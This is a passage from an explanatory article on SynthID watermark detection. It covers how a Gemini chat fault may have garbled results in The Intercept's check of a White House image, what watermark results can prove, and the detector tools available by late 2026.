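Gemini repeated its first answer in all four chats. Several of Schenk's colleagues got the same pattern with other files, even when the first file was a picture and the second a video. After each question, Gemini briefly showed a notice that it was connecting to a detection tool, so Schenk suspected that the fault arose between calling the detector and returning its result. He advised users to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Schenk's tests appeared to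 confirm this.

The same fault could have produced the third answer in The Intercept's case. If that chat had begun with Noem's photo, and Gemini had correctly found no watermark in it, Gemini would then have given the same result for the White House image. Gemini may also have confused the two pictures in the second test, since it described Levy Armstrong as stoic. The Intercept does not report whether it ran the later tests in new chats or which other files those chats contained.

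The first answer fits the fault less well. Gemini flagged two of the three files and called the third the original, whereas repeating one result would have given all three the same verdict. Schenk also uploaded files one after another, while The Intercept uploaded three at once. Gemini might have received a single result and compared the faces itself to decide which pictures the result applied to, but that would be a different mistake. Nobody has shown that the July fault already existed in January.

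By October 2026, Google was telling users on its help page to verify only one file at a time. The advice is sensible, but it came too late for The Intercept and does not show what went wrong in the first test.

### What a watermark result can prove

A SynthID mark is good evidence that a tool from Google, or now from a partner company, processed the picture, but it does not show who used the tool or which part of the picture they changed. Someone could have painted the tears by hand and then used Google's AI to sharpen the picture or add the lettering, and the detector would find the same mark. A positive result on the White House image would make a Google tool the most likely source of the tears, but would not prove it.

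A negative result is evidence that no Google tool was used, but it is only weak evidence about other companies' tools. On its help page, Google tells users that a missing watermark means Google AI did not create or edit the picture, but it also acknowledges there that alterations can make a mark undetectable. Google's newer detector website has a better description of a negative result. According to Novak, when the site finds no mark, it calls the use of a partner's tool "unlikely."

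The usefulness of either result depends heavily on whether the chatbot reports it correctly. To give a rough idea of the effect, the next table uses Gowal and colleagues' figures for the harshest setting, 99.72% detection and 0.1% false positives. It compares a detector result that reaches the user intact with one that a chatbot reverses one time in ten. The one-in-ten rate is invented.

| How the result reaches the user | A reported mark multiplies the odds of a real mark by | A reported absence divides them by |
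|---|---|---|
| Intact | About 1,000 | About 360 |
| Reversed one time in ten | About 9 | About 9 |

The drop is large because the chatbot's mistakes are far more common than the detector's. If a picture has no mark, the detector alone would falsely report a mark once in 1,000 checks, while this chatbot would report one about 101 times.

In the second case, one positive and one negative answer together leave the odds of a watermark almost unchanged. The Intercept's first and third tests roughly fit this case. Google could not reproduce the positive result, even with the exact files, which makes a watermark somewhat less likely. But Google did not describe its tests, and its staff might have used the same faulty route through Gemini.

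### Checks available by late 2026

In January, the public could check for SynthID only through Gemini. Google had opened a separate detector website in May 2025, but only to journalists, media professionals and researchers, and with a waiting list. In May 2026, Google added the check to its search tools and the Chrome browser, according to Indicator.

OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images on 19 May 2026 and released a separate detector website the same day. According to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the website also checks for Content Credentials, which are signed records of origin attached to a file. These can carry more detail than a watermark but are easier to lose, for example when someone uploads a picture to a website. If the detector finds neither signal, it gives no definite answer.

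OpenAI and Google both use SynthID, but OpenAI's detector is separate from Gemini's check. As of October, Gemini detected only watermarks from Google's own tools, so a ChatGPT image could carry a SynthID watermark and still test negative in Gemini.

Google opened its standalone detector to everyone on 7 October. According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), it covers Google, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Users no longer have to rely on a chatbot to relay the result, but they must sign in, and the detector still does not distinguish a fully AI-made picture from an edited one.

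A watermark reader can also catch pictures that general AI detectors miss. *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) tested pictures that seemed to show Trump kissing an assistant. ZeroGPT, one of the detectors in NewsGuard's audit, rated the image "93% real", while Google's new website found an OpenAI watermark.

Anyone can now repeat The Intercept's check on the White House image with the new detector instead of a chatbot, though no known report describes the result. The detector should still read a mark from January, since Gowal and colleagues say Google must keep detecting older versions of the watermark after marked pictures have spread. A clear positive would be much stronger evidence than Gemini's first answer.

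A negative result would be evidence that Google's tools were not used to alter the image, but it would not rule out ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that its detector can miss pictures that its tools made before it introduced these signals, and the White House posted the image four months before OpenAI adopted SynthID. A negative result also would not rule out Grok, which The New York Times used for one of its recreations. Novak checked another Grok picture on Google's new website, which found no SynthID mark.
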